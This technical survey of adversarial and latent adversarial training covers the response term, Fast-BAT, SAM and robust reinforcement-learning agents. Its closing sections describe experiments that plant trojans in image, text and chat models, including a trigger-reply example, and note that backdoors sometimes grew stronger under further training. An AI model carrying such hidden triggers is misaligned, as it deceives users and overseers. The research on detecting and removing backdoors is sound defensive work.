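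The penalized adversary of the previous section maximized $A = L - 1.4\delta^2$ and chose −0.5. Here $\partial^2 A/\partial\delta^2 = 2 - 2.8 = -0.8$ and $\partial^2 A/\partial\delta\,\partial w = 2$, so the sensitivity is $2/0.8 = 2.5$. The response term is $-1.4 \times 2.5 = -3.5$, and adding the direct term of −1.4 gives the full derivative, −4.9. This method doesn't need a record of the attack, but it assumes the attack reached its optimum. It also has to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every activation the adversary may edit, or approximate the inverse.

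*Finite differences* need only the perturbations that the attack returns, so the attack can be a black box. If we raise $w$ to 0.81 and run the penalized adversary again, it returns −0.475 instead of −0.5. Dividing this change of 0.025 by the 0.01 change in $w$ gives 2.5 again. However, every parameter needs its own rerun of the attack.

### Unrolling attacks on word embeddings

Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, unrolled attacks on the word embeddings of translation models and the early language model BERT. Their loss is the clean loss plus a consistency term like Kitada and Iyatomi's, and their adversary takes only a few steps. They cared more about accuracy on ordinary text than about robustness, and worried that an ordinary adversary can be so strong that the model fits the clean data badly.

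The table compares their method with SMART, which uses a similar consistency term but leaves out the response term. The translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and Adversarial NLI is a deliberately difficult test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

| Test | No adversary | SMART | With the response term |
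|---|---|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese | 30.3 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| German to English | 34.7 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| French to English | 38.2 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| English to German, 4.5 million sentences | 28.4 | 29.1 | 29.6 |
| GLUE average, development set | 81.5 | 83.8 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial NLI, development set | 46.8 | 47.8 | 49.3 |

The gains over SMART are consistent, though smallest on the large translation dataset. They may not all come from the response term, because SMART also uses a separate technique to control its updates, and its GLUE scores come from its own paper rather than a rerun. The German-to-English results give more direct evidence. SMART's score fell steadily as the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.5, while the unrolled method's score held up over a wide range of budgets. One or two attack steps were enough for good results.

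Zuo and colleagues also found that their method reached a lower training loss than SMART on two GLUE tasks. This fits the role of the response term, which rewards the agent for any change that makes the attack less effective, and so weakens the adversary. A weaker adversary is desirable when the goal is accuracy on clean text, but when the goal is robustness, the agent may learn to defeat a two-step search and remain vulnerable to a longer one.

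### Fast-BAT

*Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2022) uses implicit differentiation to train image classifiers against pixel perturbations. It starts from Fast-AT, a low-compute form of adversarial training whose attack takes a single step using only the signs of the gradient. A small change to the parameters almost never flips a sign, so the attack's response term is zero almost everywhere.

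Their method, Fast-BAT, keeps the size of the gradient as well as its sign. When the adversary maximizes the agent's loss, its perturbation is

$$\delta^* = \text{Proj}_S\Big(z + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_\delta L(\theta, z)\Big),$$

where $z$ is a starting perturbation and $1/\lambda$ is the step size. This is the exact solution of a simplified problem, in which the adversary maximizes a straight-line approximation to the loss around $z$ minus a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta - z\|^2$. If we ignore the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels, the sensitivity has a simple form. A pixel that has reached its limit doesn't respond to the parameters at all, and any other pixel responds at a rate of $1/\lambda$ times the mixed second derivative of the loss. Including the curvature took about a third more time and raised accuracy under attack only from 48.8% to 49.1%.

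The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 for two perturbation budgets, 8/255 and 16/255 per pixel. "Attacked" means accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with 10 restarts. Fast-AT-GA adds a penalty to Fast-AT that keeps the loss gradient pointing in the same direction for perturbations within the budget.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Attacked, 16/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
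| Fast-AT | 82.4% | 45.5% | 44.2% | 21.8% | 7.7 |
| Fast-AT-GA | 79.7% | 47.3% | 58.3% | 26.0% | 25.1 |
| Fast-BAT | 80.0% | 48.8% | 68.2% | 27.7% | 20.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 81.4% | 50.6% | 61.6% | 31.1% | 121.5 |

Fast-BAT clearly beats the other fast methods under attack. It also beats training against two-step PGD, which reached 44.6% and 24.3%. Two-step PGD is a fairer comparison than Fast-AT because Fast-BAT also takes two gradient steps, the first of which produces its starting point $z$.

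There was no sign that the network had merely learned to obstruct the search for attacks by masking its gradients. If it had, attacks built on a different network might well have done more damage than attacks built on the network itself. Instead, the network was 78% accurate against attacks that Zhang and colleagues built on a separate, ordinarily trained network, and 48.7% accurate against attacks built on itself.

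It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the response term. Following the full derivative would give the direct and response terms the same learning rate, but the paper sets the response term's rate to 0.5% of the direct term's at the smaller budget and about 1% at the larger one. Robust accuracy varied between 20.5% and 27.7% in a test of different rates, but three of the four results are identical to results in a separate test of the attack's step size, so the two settings apparently changed together. The experiments support Fast-BAT as a whole but don't isolate the effect of the response term.

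### Do constraints keep the response term alive?

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues argue that the response term matters even when the adversary's loss is the negative of the agent's. They agree that the term vanishes when the perturbation has no limit, because the slope of the loss with respect to $\delta$ is zero at an unconstrained maximum. With a limit, the maximum may lie on the boundary, where the slope isn't zero. They conclude that the response term "cannot be omitted in general".

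The conclusion doesn't follow from a nonzero slope, because the response term multiplies that slope by how much the pixel moves when the parameters change. At an exact maximum, this product is zero for every pixel. If a pixel lies strictly within its limits, the slope of the loss with respect to it is zero. If it is held at a limit, the slope may be large, but a small change to the parameters doesn't move it.

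The paper's own optimality conditions give the same answer. Let the rows of $B_0$ describe the limits that are holding pixels back, and let $\mu$ contain the corresponding multipliers, which measure how hard the adversary pushes against each limit. When the two losses are opposites, the conditions become

$$\nabla_\delta L = B_0^\top \mu \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Big(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} B_0^\top = 0.$$

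Substituting the first into the second shows that the response term, $(d\delta^*/d\theta)^\top \nabla_\delta L$, is zero. The argument assumes that the maximum is unique and varies smoothly with $\theta$, and that the limits don't depend on the agent. The same result held for an L2 budget in the previous section.

Fast-BAT has a nonzero response term because its attack solves the simplified problem instead of maximizing the loss. For the two-parameter agent with $z = 0$ and $\lambda = 2$, the simplified attack is the half-gradient step from the previous section, which stops short of the maximum at −0.2 and has a response term of −0.8. The true maximum under the same limit is at −0.5, where the response term is 0. If we lower $\lambda$ below 0.8, the simplified attack also reaches the limit, which removes its response term. Fast-BAT correctly includes this term because it is part of the derivative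 of the loss against the attack that Fast-BAT runs.

### Adversaries modelled as algorithms

If a real attack seldom finds the maximum, we could give up on the worst-case loss and train against the attack itself. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, worked out this approach. Their adversary has a fixed list of algorithms $\mathcal{A}_1, \dots, \mathcal{A}_k$, runs them all and uses the most damaging result, so the agent's problem is

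$$\min_\theta \max_{i} L\big(\theta, \mathcal{A}_i(\theta)\big).$$

The agent follows the full derivative of this loss, including the effect of $\theta$ on what each algorithm returns. Fiez and colleagues proved that training then makes almost steady progress on average toward a point where no small change to $\theta$ helps, and that it cannot cycle. The proof requires each algorithm's output and its derivative to vary smoothly with the parameters.

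Plain gradient ascent qualifies, although its sensitivity can in principle grow exponentially with the number of steps. The sensitivities of 0.5, 1.25 and 2.375 in the first table are the start of such growth. But when the researchers measured the size of the full gradient in a trained digit classifier, for attacks of 20 to 100 steps, they saw no exponential growth.

PGD doesn't qualify, because its derivative can jump when the projection begins to bind, as it did at the fourth step of that table. LAT normally uses PGD, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

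For the same reason, their experiment on handwritten digits used an attack of ten gradient steps on the pixels, with no projection and hence no budget. In five runs of each method, networks trained with the full derivative were more accurate under attack than networks trained with the constant-perturbation update. The advantage held against attacks with more steps and against a different optimizer. But an attack without a budget is especially sensitive to the agent, because small input gradients in the agent directly shorten the attack's steps. They would not shorten the steps of PGD with a fixed step length.

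A simpler experiment from the same paper shows that the full derivative's advantage should disappear when the second network has nearly converged, because the two gradients are then almost the same. A generator with one parameter, whose correct value was 0, trained against a second network that restarted from a random point and took a fixed number of steps. With 100 steps, neither update brought the parameter to 0, but the full derivative came considerably closer. With 1,000 steps, the second network had nearly converged, and both updates brought the parameter to 0.

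### When neither side looks ahead

The guarantee against cycling matters because the agent in the previous section, which trained to completion against each perturbation in turn, never settled. Balcan and colleagues call this procedure alternating best response. They proved that it may not converge for a linear classifier whose inputs mix features that survive an attack with features that don't, and they also observed non-convergence in experiments.

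Their game has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium, a choice of classifier and perturbation from which neither side gains by changing alone, and the classifier at that equilibrium is provably robust. The two-parameter agent's game has no pure equilibrium when $v$ is fixed at 1, because at $w = 1$ the adversary always gains by moving to one end of its budget, and the agent then gains by moving $w$ away from 1. An equilibrium does exist if the adversary may pick +0.5 or −0.5 at random with equal probability, and $w = 1$ is then the agent's best reply.

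This is a reason to avoid complete best responses, but not necessarily to compute the response term. As the previous section showed, an agent that takes small constant-perturbation steps and faces a new attack before each step also settles near $w = 1$.

### Rerunning the attack for every parameter

*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) uses finite differences when the trainer can see the perturbations but not the procedure that produces them. For each parameter, the method makes a copy of the agent with only that parameter changed, runs the attack on that copy to get a new perturbation, and divides the resulting change in the perturbation by the change in the parameter. Each parameter needs a separate query because changing them all together would reveal only their combined effect.

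On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 10/255 per pixel, the method reached 77.2% accuracy on clean images and 39.1% under attack. Fast-BAT reached 76.0% and 39.8%, and Fast-AT 73.3% and 32.6%. The result is impressive for a method that treats the attack as a black box, but two other differences might explain it. The method was trained against PGD, while Fast-AT was trained against a single-step attack, and it was not compared with ordinary training against the same PGD attack. It also used a learning rate that cycled between 0 and 2, while the others used constant rates of 0.1 or less. If PGD came close to the maximum, the response term would have been close to zero, and the stronger attack would be the more likely explanation.

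The amount of computation is also puzzling. A full pass over the parameters requires one attack per parameter plus one more, and this classifier has 11,172,170 parameters. At a thousandth of a second per attack, a single pass would take about three hours. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that full passes suit problems with a moderate number of parameters. For large networks, they suggest querying a random subset or training only a small set of added parameters, and they leave the analysis of these shortcuts to future work.

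They also ran an experiment with a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but it didn't involve perturbations. The method adjusted only two numbers, the weights on two groups of training examples.

### Perturbing the weights instead

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) perturbs the network's weights during training, in the hope of finding weights whose neighbors also have a low loss, since such networks often do better on new data:

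$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta).$$

SAM usually takes one gradient step of length $\rho$, computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original weights. Like LAT, it treats $\delta$ as a constant. Keeping the response term would require second derivatives of the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which introduced SAM, dropped them to save time. In an initial experiment that included them, performance "surprisingly" got worse.

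Leaving out the response term does little harm because the term is small when $\rho$ is small. The perturbation has a fixed length, so a small change in the weights can only turn it, at right angles to the original gradient. The response term therefore comes only from the small difference between the gradients at the original and shifted weights. For small $\rho$, halving $\rho$ cuts the term to about a quarter but only halves the change SAM makes to the ordinary gradient. To first order, that change is the same as the effect of adding a penalty of $\rho$ times the length of the gradient. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) examines this correspondence. This does not explain why including the response term should make performance worse.

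*Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) offers a geometric account of why the shortcut works. Chen and Zhou plotted the loss around an image classifier's weights during training. The gradient at the shifted weights pointed more directly toward the nearby point with the highest loss than the gradient at the original weights did, so stepping against it leads away from the high-loss region more directly. In simulations on a two-dimensional function, this direction could get worse when SAM took more steps to find the shifted weights, which may explain why SAM with several steps works less well than expected.

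A stronger search doesn't necessarily help SAM, though it usually helps adversarial training on inputs. SAM is only a loose guide to LAT, because SAM's adversary perturbs the same weights that training updates. Still, it is one case where the more complete derivative did worse.

### What the extra computation buys

Unrolling takes less computation than one might expect from the size of $d\delta/d\theta$, because software can multiply by that matrix without writing it out. Fiez and colleagues estimate that the full derivative takes at most twice the computation of running the attack and evaluating the loss. Memory may be a bigger obstacle. A straightforward implementation stores the intermediate values of every attack step until the backward pass, so a 16-step attack on an early layer of a language model would store the values from 16 passes through nearly the whole model.

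The same resources could be used for a longer attack. Seven-step PGD ignores the response term and still produced more robust classifiers than Fast-BAT at both budgets, although it took about six times as long and lost more clean accuracy at the larger budget. For an untargeted adversary with a fixed budget, a longer search is probably the better use of resources, since it both strengthens the attack and shrinks the response term. The response term looks most useful when resources allow only one or two steps.

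By contrast, with a targeted adversary like the one in Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak training, the response term may persist however long the adversary searches. It would therefore be interesting to compare the two updates on deep activations in language models, but none of these papers does so. Zuo and colleagues perturbed word embeddings, the Fast-BAT and digit experiments perturbed pixels, and SAM perturbs weights.

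An experimenter could check whether the comparison is worth running with only one extra attack. After a small ordinary update, they would measure the perturbed loss with the old perturbation and with a new one from an attack with the same random start. The difference between the two losses is approximately the response term's contribution along that update. If it is consistently tiny compared with the improvement under the old perturbation, the constant-perturbation update is good enough.

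## Agents that act over many steps

The training losses described so far score an agent's output on a given input, and that output doesn't affect the next input. But an agent that browses a website or controls a robot partly determines its next input. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where a language model had to put two CDs in a safe. With its activations intact, the model finished in 18 steps. When the experimenters switched off a random 1% of its hidden channels, it left one CD on a shelf, kept taking the other back out of the safe, and reached the 50-step limit without finishing.

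Reinforcement learning trains such agents by trial and error. The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token or a whole command. After each action, the environment supplies a reward and a new state. A complete run is called a rollout, and its return $R$ is the sum of its rewards. Many methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1.

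Small disturbances can add up over a rollout. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, prove a bound on this effect. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the perturbation changes the action probabilities in any state by a total of at most $\kappa$, the expected return changes by at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, the bound is 20, and no return can exceed 100. In a single decision, the same disturbance could change the expected reward by at most 0.001. The theorem concerns perturbed observations, but its proof uses only the change in action probabilities, so the theorem also covers perturbed hidden activations.

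### The gradient of expected return

Let $\delta_t$ be the perturbation at step $t$. A rollout $\tau$ has probability

$$p_\theta(\tau) = P(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \delta_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and training should raise the expected return $J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$. We usually can't differentiate through the environment, but we can differentiate the probabilities. Since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$,

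$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \delta_t) \Big].$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's probabilities drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$. The result is the policy gradient, and following it makes the actions in high-return rollouts more likely.

Both the rollouts and the log-probabilities in this formula come from the perturbed agent, so an experimenter has to save each $\delta_t$ and reapply it when computing the update.

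### What goes wrong without the perturbation

Suppose the agent makes one decision, between a safe action and an unsafe one. It picks the safe action with probability 0.9 without the perturbation and 0.3 with it. The network gives each action a score, or logit, and a softmax turns the two logits into probabilities. If $p$ is the probability of the safe action, the derivative of an action's log-probability with respect to the safe action's logit is $1-p$ for the safe action and $-p$ for the unsafe one. The table shows the expected gradient on the safe action's logit when the perturbed agent generates the data.

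| Log-probability computed | Safe earns 1, unsafe 0 | Safe earns 0, unsafe −1 |
|---|---|---|
| With the perturbation | 0.3 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.7 × (−1) × (−0.3) = 0.21 |
| Without it | 0.3 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.7 × (−1) × (−0.9) = 0.63 |

Both reward schemes give 1 more reward for the safe action, so the gradient of expected reward is the same under both. Without the perturbation, the update differs by a factor of 21 between the two schemes, so it isn't the gradient of expected reward for any agent.

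Reweighting can correct the mismatch. We multiply each sample by the ratio of the clean agent's probability of the action to the perturbed agent's. This ratio is 3 for the safe action and 1/7 for the unsafe one. The expected gradient is then 0.09 under both schemes, but it is the clean agent's gradient, so it doesn't directly train the agent to withstand the perturbation. The weights also multiply over a rollout. Ten safe choices in a row would have a weight of 59,049, and the perturbed agent makes them only about once in 170,000 rollouts.

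Most methods subtract an average reward before updating, which hides part of the problem. If we subtract the perturbed agent's average, the update computed without the perturbation also comes to 0.21, but it still trains the wrong features. If the logit is $w \cdot h$, the correct gradient for $w$ is $0.21(h+\delta)$, and leaving out the perturbation gives $0.21h$. With the activations from the earlier training step, $h = (-2, -1)$ and $h + \delta = (-0.2, 1.4)$, the two updates would move the second weight in opposite directions.

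Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, measured the damage for dropout, which sets a random fraction of hidden activations to zero during training. They compared drawing a new random mask for the update, as most software does, with reusing the mask from the rollout. They trained HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with PPO, which limits how much an update can gain from changing the action probabilities, and A2C, which has no such limit. The table shows each algorithm's performance as a share of its performance without dropout.

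| Dropout | A2C, new masks | A2C, saved masks | PPO, new masks | PPO, saved masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 77% | 61% | 95% |
| 25% | 0% | 72% | 21% | 82% |
| 50% | 0% | 49% | 7% | 55% |

Saved masks weren't always better than new ones. PPO did about equally well with either on a hopping robot with 10% dropout, and it did better with new masks on the video game Breakout with 50% dropout.

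Hausknecht and Wagener justify reusing the mask by treating it as part of the action, as if the agent chose a mask and a movement together. The mask's probability doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. An adversary's choice of perturbation does depend on $\theta$, so by the same argument the gradient includes an extra term for how that choice changes with $\theta$.

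### An adversary that plans ahead

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut along a ledge or a longer detour. The shortcut earns 1 immediately. Both routes earn 5 at the end, but a robot that falls off the ledge gets −10 instead. The adversary can force the robot to take either route, and at first it can always make the robot fall.

An undisturbed robot on the shortcut gets a return of 6. An adversary that only tries to lower the next reward forces the robot to take the detour, for a return of 5. An adversary that plans ahead sends the robot onto the ledge and then pushes it off, for a return of −9. Attacking each step separately can therefore badly underestimate the worst case, and can even keep the agent away from danger.

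To plan, the adversary needs $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the attack continues afterwards. It chooses the $\delta$ that minimizes $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s, \delta)\, Q(s,a)$. PGD can search for this $\delta$ at each step, but $Q$ must first be learned, and then relearned as the agent changes. With the agent's parameters fixed, the adversary's task is a reinforcement learning problem whose actions are perturbations.

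Holding such an adversary constant doesn't mean ignoring everything it does. Let its rule be $\delta_t = \mu_\theta(s_t)$. The policy gradient accounts for the agent reaching different states and for the perturbations that the current rule prescribes there, because both affect the returns. It leaves out changes to the rule itself:

$$\text{response term} = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_t \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \delta_t)}{\partial \delta_t}\, \frac{d\mu_\theta(s_t)}{d\theta} \Big].$$

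This term is zero if the adversary exactly minimizes the agent's expected return and the conditions of Danskin's theorem hold. Even then, a large update can raise the return less than expected, because the adversary may change its rule. Suppose training has reduced the robot's chance of falling under attack to $q$, so the shortcut now returns $6 - 15q$ on average. At $q = 0.1$ this is 4.5, less than the detour's 5, so the adversary still chooses the ledge. If it kept the same rule, lowering $q$ to 0 would raise the return to 6. But once $q$ drops below 1/15, the adversary does better by forcing the detour, so the agent gets only 5.

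### Perturbing the environment or the observations

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained agents against an adversary that is also a policy and acts at every step. The adversary changes the environment, not the agent's activations. In one task, the agent merges onto a highway while the adversary controls how aggressively another car accelerates. In the other, the agent lands a spacecraft while the adversary delays the agent's commands by up to ten steps.

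The adversary maximizes $-\alpha J + (1-\alpha)V^*$, where $V^*$ is the best return that any agent could get in the environment it creates. The second term discourages it from making the task impossible. It also gives the response term a job to do. At the adversary's optimum, the slopes of the two terms cancel, so

$$\alpha \nabla_\psi J = (1-\alpha) \nabla_\psi V^*,$$

where $\psi$ are the adversary's parameters. At $\alpha = 1$ the slope of $J$ is zero, and the response term is zero with it. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the slope of $J$ equals the slope of $V^*$, which generally isn't zero. Huang and colleagues computed the response term by implicit differentiation.

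In the highway task, the fully opposed adversary blocked the lane, and the agent learned only to drive to the end of the ramp. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the response term, the agent learned to merge and move quickly to the far lane, and it coped much better with other levels of aggressiveness. This comparison changes both the adversary's goal and the agent's update. The landing task is a cleaner test because only the learning algorithm changed, with $\alpha$ kept at 0.5. Adding the response term made training steadier and the results less variable across five runs.

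Bukharin and colleagues' method, ERNIE, perturbs observations, which are inputs. It trains several agents to cooperate and adds a consistency penalty to each agent's usual loss, which penalizes differences between its outputs on the clean and perturbed observations. During training the agents always act on clean observations, so the perturbation never affects what happens next. This avoids the mismatch in the two-action example, but it also means the agents never practice recovering from mistakes the adversary caused.

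ERNIE can include the response term by unrolling the attack, as Zuo and colleagues did for word embeddings. In the ERNIE experiments, agents trained with COMA or QCOMBO controlled four traffic lights on a two-by-two grid and were then tested under changed conditions. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Test | No adversary | Constant perturbation | With response term |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMA, training conditions | −94.0 | −83.1 | −78.4 |
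| COMA, light observation noise | −108.1 | −84.7 | −86.4 |
| COMA, heavy observation noise | −113.2 | −101.4 | −102.5 |
| COMA, six-by-six grid | −330.6 | −319.2 | −337.3 |
| QCOMBO, four-by-four grid | −401.6 | −221.2 | −217.2 |
| QCOMBO, six-by-six grid | −320.7 | −213.2 | −152.6 |

The penalty helped in every row when the update treated the perturbation as constant. Adding the response term improved results a lot further in one row, but with COMA on the large grid the agents did slightly worse than with no adversary. The differences under observation noise are smaller than the variation between runs. These results are not strong evidence that the response term is worth computing, at least for this kind of penalty.

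Training an agent to withstand small changes in its observations can also give it new weaknesses. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) compared ordinary Atari agents with ones trained against perturbed pixels. The smallest perturbations that changed the robust agents' actions had less fine detail than those that worked on the ordinary agents. Blanking one pixel at a time showed that, in some games, the robust agents had become sensitive to different parts of the screen.

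### Noise in a language model's activations

Several recent experiments perturb hidden activations during reinforcement learning of language models, but mostly with random noise. Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026), in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels*, used such noise to make a model try more varied answers to geometry problems. Their training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. For half of each group, they added noise to the last hidden layer after the model had read the question. They computed log-probabilities without the noise and did not reweight.

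This is a mild form of the mismatch in the two-action example, because the noise directly affects only the first generated token. If half the samples in that example come from the clean agent and half from the perturbed one, the average reward is 0.6 and the expected update on the safe logit is 0.24 (before GRPO divides by the spread of rewards). The average of the two agents' true gradients is 0.15. The extra 0.09 comes from favoring the actions of whichever half did better, so the mismatch here at least pushes the update in a useful direction.

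The gains were small. Over two training runs, average accuracy on five other benchmarks rose from 51.9% to 52.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 60.1% to 61.4% for a newer 8-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed at 45.0%. Jerge and colleagues tested all the models without noise, so these figures don't measure robustness to perturbed activations.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, generating rollouts with the clean model and adding noise to the input of every layer during the update. They wanted to stabilize training, since the software that generates text gives slightly different probabilities from the software that computes updates. Their loss weights each action by its probability under the noisy model divided by its probability in the rollout. In the two-action example, these weights are 1/3 and 7, and give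 the correct gradient for the perturbed agent, 0.21, under both reward schemes.

Weighting each token separately corrects for the choice of that token but not for the text before it, which still comes from the clean model. Weighting whole sequences corrects for both in principle, but a few unlikely tokens can then dominate the weight. On math problems answered in one turn, the token version averaged 37.9%, the sequence version 36.8% and ordinary GRPO 35.8%. When a larger model could run Python code over several turns, the sequence version did best at 50.5%, followed by the token version at 49.6% and ordinary GRPO at 46.6%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the token version's bias matters more in longer interactions, where the two models diverge more.

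Noise can also be part of the action itself. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes earlier work that uses GRPO to train a model that reasons in vectors instead of words. The training adds Gaussian noise to these vectors, again for exploration.

Wang and colleagues' method is the closest to LAT for an acting agent. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online store. Before each batch of rollouts, they drew random noise and multiplied hidden channels in every layer by one plus that noise, keeping the same noise for the rollouts and the update. One version used equally strong noise everywhere, while their preferred version used weaker noise in channels where a small change affected the training objective more. They also tried an adversarial version based on SAM that perturbed the same hidden channels instead of the weights. The table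 gives success rates on WebShop, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Undisturbed | Strong noise | 20% of channels removed | Weights rounded to 6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.0% | 18.7% | 2.3% | 45.2% |
| Equal noise | 50.6% | 17.9% | 0.3% | 39.8% |
| Adversarial | 52.3% | 15.2% | 0.6% | 34.9% |
| Noise scaled by sensitivity | 60.0% | 30.1% | 12.4% | 55.7% |

Scaling the noise clearly helped, including against kinds of damage not used in training. The other two versions, equal noise and adversarial training, did worse than ordinary training in all of these tests, but they looked better on ALFWorld. There, equal noise raised success under strong noise from 65.0% to 72.3%, and the adversarial version did best of all when the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits.

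The adversarial result is weaker evidence about LAT than it seems. The clean agent generated the rollouts, and the adversary perturbed it only during the update. In the loss as Wang and colleagues define it, the perturbation appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the probability ratio, so the ratio doesn't correct for the rollouts being generated without it. The adversary's budget was also tiny. Training collapsed with a budget of 0.1, so they cut it to 0.005 for all the channels combined. Their equal noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in *each* channel, which gives an L2 norm of about 9.5 in a single layer of 8,960 channels. A fairer test would let the adversary perturb the agent during the rollout, then reuse the same perturbations in the update.

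## Experiments with untargeted adversaries

Training against an untargeted adversary might remove failures that nobody has described. Experimenters can't test this directly, because they can only measure failures they know about. Casper and colleagues therefore tested known failures that they had kept out of training. They planted trojans in a model, trained it further on clean data and checked whether the trojans weakened. They also tested the model with held-out attacks, which are kinds of attack not used in its training.

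Each experiment first fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to implant eight trojans, then fine-tuned it on clean data in one of three ways: with PGD attacks on the inputs, PGD attacks on the hidden activations, or random noise added to the hidden activations. The noise had the same norm as the activation attacks. For language models, the "input" attacks perturbed word embeddings.

Training for robustness often lowers accuracy on ordinary data, so a single run of each method would make a poor comparison. Casper and colleagues trained with several budgets and tested each run at several checkpoints. A checkpoint is on the Pareto frontier if every checkpoint that beats it on ordinary data or on robustness does worse on the other. A larger area under a method's frontier means the method offers better trade-offs.

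The frontier makes every method look better than it would in practice, though, because it consists of the checkpoints that did best in the trojan test. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test, and would need luck to choose the budget and stopping time that produce those checkpoints.

### Images

The image experiment used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and the ImageNet photographs. The network had eight trojans, each of which made it give a particular wrong label when a trigger was present. Four triggers were 64-by-64-pixel patches, and four were natural features that some photographs already contained. Casper and colleagues trained the network for one pass through the clean training set, then tested it with the triggers and with 18 held-out attacks.

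Every checkpoint on the frontiers came from LAT. LAT's improvement in the area under the frontier was 68% larger than the improvement from input training for both held-out attacks and patch trojans, and 1.5% larger for natural-feature trojans. A 68% larger improvement means that LAT added 1.68 units of area for each unit that input training added.

LAT's lead on held-out attacks is partly due to weak results from input training, where most checkpoints from most runs withstood the attacks less well than the network had before the second stage. LAT's lead on natural-feature trojans is tiny, probably because clean photographs also contain those features, with the correct labels, so ordinary fine-tuning can remove the trojans whatever the adversary does. The patches don't appear in clean photographs, so they are the better test of whether LAT can remove a trojan without its trigger.

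### Injury descriptions

The text classification experiments used DeBERTa-v3-large, trained to recognize passages in which somebody gets hurt. The poisoned data contained eight trojans, each a mislabeled sentence repeated 250 times. Four described injuries but were labeled harmless, and four described harmless events, such as a robot doctor healing a patient, but were labeled as injuries. The held-out attacks were passages that people had written to fool this kind of classifier.

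The score was the probability that the classifier ranks a random injury passage above a random harmless one. LAT improved the area by only 1.1% more than input training did for the held-out attacks and 1.0% more for the trojans. LAT did best where clean and robust performance were most evenly balanced, but some points elsewhere on the frontier came from the other methods.

LAT's lead is small enough that tuning could explain it. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by trial and error on the same task, and input training has no such setting. A developer guarding against an unforeseen attack couldn't use results against that attack to pick the layer.

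### Trojans that grew stronger

The text-generation experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat and two collections of conversations, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and BeaverTails. For each collection, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. They planted each trojan in 25 of the desirable ones. One trojan paired the keyword "charlie" with the reply "That stolen figurine would hide creatively for an unknown grapefruit!" In the second stage, they trained on 10,000 desirable examples, hoping to raise the model's loss on both the trojans and the undesirable text.

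On BeaverTails, latent adversarial training (LAT) made the model forget undesirable text with less harm to its performance on desirable text than adversarial training on inputs did. On the Anthropic data, the two methods performed about equally well, and the loss on good and bad replies rose and fell together, probably because the two kinds of reply are similar.

In the trojan experiments, LAT beat input training on the Anthropic data, but input training beat LAT on BeaverTails, even though the trojans were identical. The BeaverTails experiment was the only one in which input training was broadly better. Casper and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The reversal suggests that the choice of clean data can matter more than where the adversary makes its edits.

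With certain settings and stopping times, all three methods lowered the model's loss on the trojans, making it more likely to produce the planted text, even though the training data contained no triggers. Hubinger and colleagues had reported a similar effect of adversarial training on a language model with a backdoor. An adversary can't fully explain the effect in the Llama runs, because random noise also produced it. The trojans had originally appeared among desirable examples, so more training on desirable examples may have strengthened them, but the experiment doesn't test this.

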